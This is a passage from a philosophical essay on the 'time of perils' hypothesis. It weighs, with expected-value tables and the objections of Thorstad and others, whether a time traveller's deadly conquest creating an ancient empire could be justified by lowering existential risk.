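| Risk per century after the perils | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 20 dangerous centuries |
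|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

The trade is well worth making on any estimate of the loss if the perils last two centuries and the later risk is 0.01%. If the perils last twenty centuries and the later risk is 0.1%, a gain of two points barely outweighs even the lowest estimate of the loss, because people who survive one dangerous century then have to survive many more before they reach safety.

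The proposer could reply that the promised gain was a better chance of ever reaching safety, not just of surviving one century. Each percentage point added to that chance is worth a hundredth of the value of the safe future, however long the dangerous period lasts. But the longer it lasts, the harder it is to add a point. At a 20% risk per century, humanity has only a 1.2% chance of surviving twenty centuries, so the empire would have to nearly double that chance to add one point.

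### Thorstad's doubts

Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis is probably false. People believe the risk is high because new technology is so destructive, and future technology will probably be even more destructive. So someone who expects the risk to fall has to explain how we'll learn to control that technology.

The astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity would become wiser, and Ord hopes that it will grow up and acquire virtues such as patience and prudence. Thorstad objects that neither explains why this should happen soon or how it would reduce the risk so much. For example, countries can appoint commissioners to speak for future generations, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are. A conquering emperor wouldn't need the approval of voters, but he would still need the support of his generals.

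Others expect wealth to make the world safe, as it does in Aschenbrenner's growth model. Thorstad objects that technology is the main source of danger, and points out that spending more on safety doesn't always make people safer. For example, someone could misuse a system for deflecting asteroids to cause an impact. The model also assumes that society spends the right amount on safety, although each country would rather leave the expense to others.

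Finally, people might settle other planets, so that no single disaster could reach everyone. This would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at only one in ten thousand. A colony on Mars would help much less against a hostile AI or a disease that travellers could carry there. Settlements around distant stars might have years of warning, but people won't reach them for many millennia.

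Thorstad leaves out the possibility that advanced AI ends the dangerous period by putting humanity under a single agency able to manage the risks. A commenter on *Summary* calls this omission very unsatisfactory, because that possibility seems to be the main reason people believe in the hypothesis. Another commenter, Wei Dai, argues more generally that once a civilisation has discovered nearly every technology, nothing new can surprise it, and it can build defences against every danger it knows about. The risk would then stay high only if there were some danger against which the civilisation had no defence that it had the resources to build, which he thinks is perhaps 20% likely. This seems to me a better reason for expecting safety than a general hope for wisdom, but it gives no estimate of how many dangerous centuries come first.

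### A defence from international relations

Jebari and Adler defend the hypothesis by arguing that a world system of governance will probably emerge and make war and arms races much less likely. They rely on Wendt's argument about recognition and on liberal theories, which hold that trade, shared institutions and democracy gradually tie countries together until war between them is practically impossible, as in the European Union. World trade grew from about 25% of global output in 1972 to about 63% in 2022. They take trends like this as a reason to expect such a system within a few centuries rather than a few millennia.

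Trade alone is weak evidence, since Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. Jebari and Adler say their argument may not strengthen the case for a billion years of survival, but that it makes the following centuries and perhaps millennia more likely to be survivable. If a safe period lasted 10,000 years on average, lowering the risk by one percentage point would be worth about 100 years, which is slightly more than the 80 years the plan would lose but far less than 2,000.

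If our own history is heading for a world system anyway, each percentage point cut from existential risk is more valuable, but the empire could cut fewer points.

### A small chance of an enormous future

Thorstad's critics say the hypothesis doesn't have to be probable. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, quoted in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*, argues that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation. Suppose there is a 1% chance that humanity will last a billion years, or ten million centuries, if it survives the dangerous period. Lowering the risk by one percentage point is then worth 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000,000, or a thousand centuries, which is fifty times the highest estimate of the loss. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, gives 10⁵² as an example of how many people the future could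 hold, which would make the loss even smaller by comparison.

This reply works against Thorstad, but it gives the Mohists little support. If a fall of one point is worth a thousand centuries, a rise of 0.02 points is as bad as losing twenty. A slight error about the empire's effect on the risk would therefore matter more than all the human life between 400 BC and 1750. The plan's value depends almost entirely on whether it lowers or raises the risk, and nobody can estimate its effect to within 0.02 points.

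Acting on very small probabilities of enormous gains also leads to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger could get anyone to do anything by promising a large enough reward. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) recommends that before acting on such a calculation, we check that the probability has a lower limit we trust and look for other hypotheses with equally large stakes. The time traveller has many of these, including the pamphlets for America's founders, which could also affect a billion years of history without requiring a war.

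### If the end has a fixed date

In all these calculations, humanity's future after the dangerous period is equally long whenever it begins, so the lost centuries are never made up. In Ord's other case, the end comes on a fixed date, so extra centuries at the end replace the lost ones.

Suppose that both histories have an 80% chance of getting through the dangerous period, and that in our history the survivors then have 1,000 centuries until some external event ends everything. Under the empire, they get through twenty centuries earlier and so have 1,020. If those centuries are like the present one, the expected gain is 0.8 × 20, or 16 centuries, against a loss of 0.8 centuries. The empire comes out ahead even though it is no safer, and it could be about one and a half percentage points more dangerous before the advantage disappeared.

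But if the fixed date is a billion years away, the empire can be only about 0.00015 points more dangerous, because two thousand extra years matter almost nothing in a future that long, though they matter a lot in one of 100,000 years. The longer the future the proposer imagines, the less it matters which kind of end humanity has.

### Who pays for the gain

The critic set moral uncertainty aside when making the concession. Thorstad also accepts his opponents' ethics for the sake of argument, because he wants to show that their conclusion is doubtful even on their own assumptions. But many people would reject the trade without doing any calculations.

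Any large change in 400 BC would affect who meets whom, so within a few generations everyone born would be someone who never existed in our history. We can't say that the billions of people they replace would be worse off, because those people would never exist. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this puzzle the non-identity problem. Anyone who concludes from it that the absence of those billions is no loss must also accept that it is no gain for trillions of future people to exist.

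On this view, what matters is harm to people who do exist. Lowering the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people alive today by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. If the conquest were as deadly as the Mongols', it would kill between 7.5 and 22.5 million people, so the empire would have to lower the risk by between about 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points to save as many lives as it took. The proposer's claim would pass this test, but by a far smaller margin than when trillions of future people were counted.

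*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) raises the possibility that the past is valuable only for the opportunities it gives to people alive today. If so, the lost centuries would not matter, provided that the empire made the same discoveries. But people born in a thousand years could say the same about us. A farmer in the year 900 who loved her children had a life that was good for her, whatever it led to.

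The puzzle's rules also offer a way to avoid this problem, because its author remarked that the old timeline doesn't disappear when the traveller leaves. If so, the people of our history have still lived their lives, and the plan takes nothing from them. The traveller is choosing what kind of new world to start, and the lost centuries are only ones a different new world would have had.

A lower extinction risk wouldn't help the people the traveller would meet. A fall of one percentage point changes the outcome in one case out of a hundred. In the other ninety-nine, humanity survives or dies out regardless, and the soldiers and townspeople killed in the conquest die for nothing. Governments often impose burdens on people to prevent unlikely disasters, but those who bear them usually get some of the protection. A family killed in the siege of a rival capital in 390 BC would have had no say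 in the conquest and would get no protection from it.
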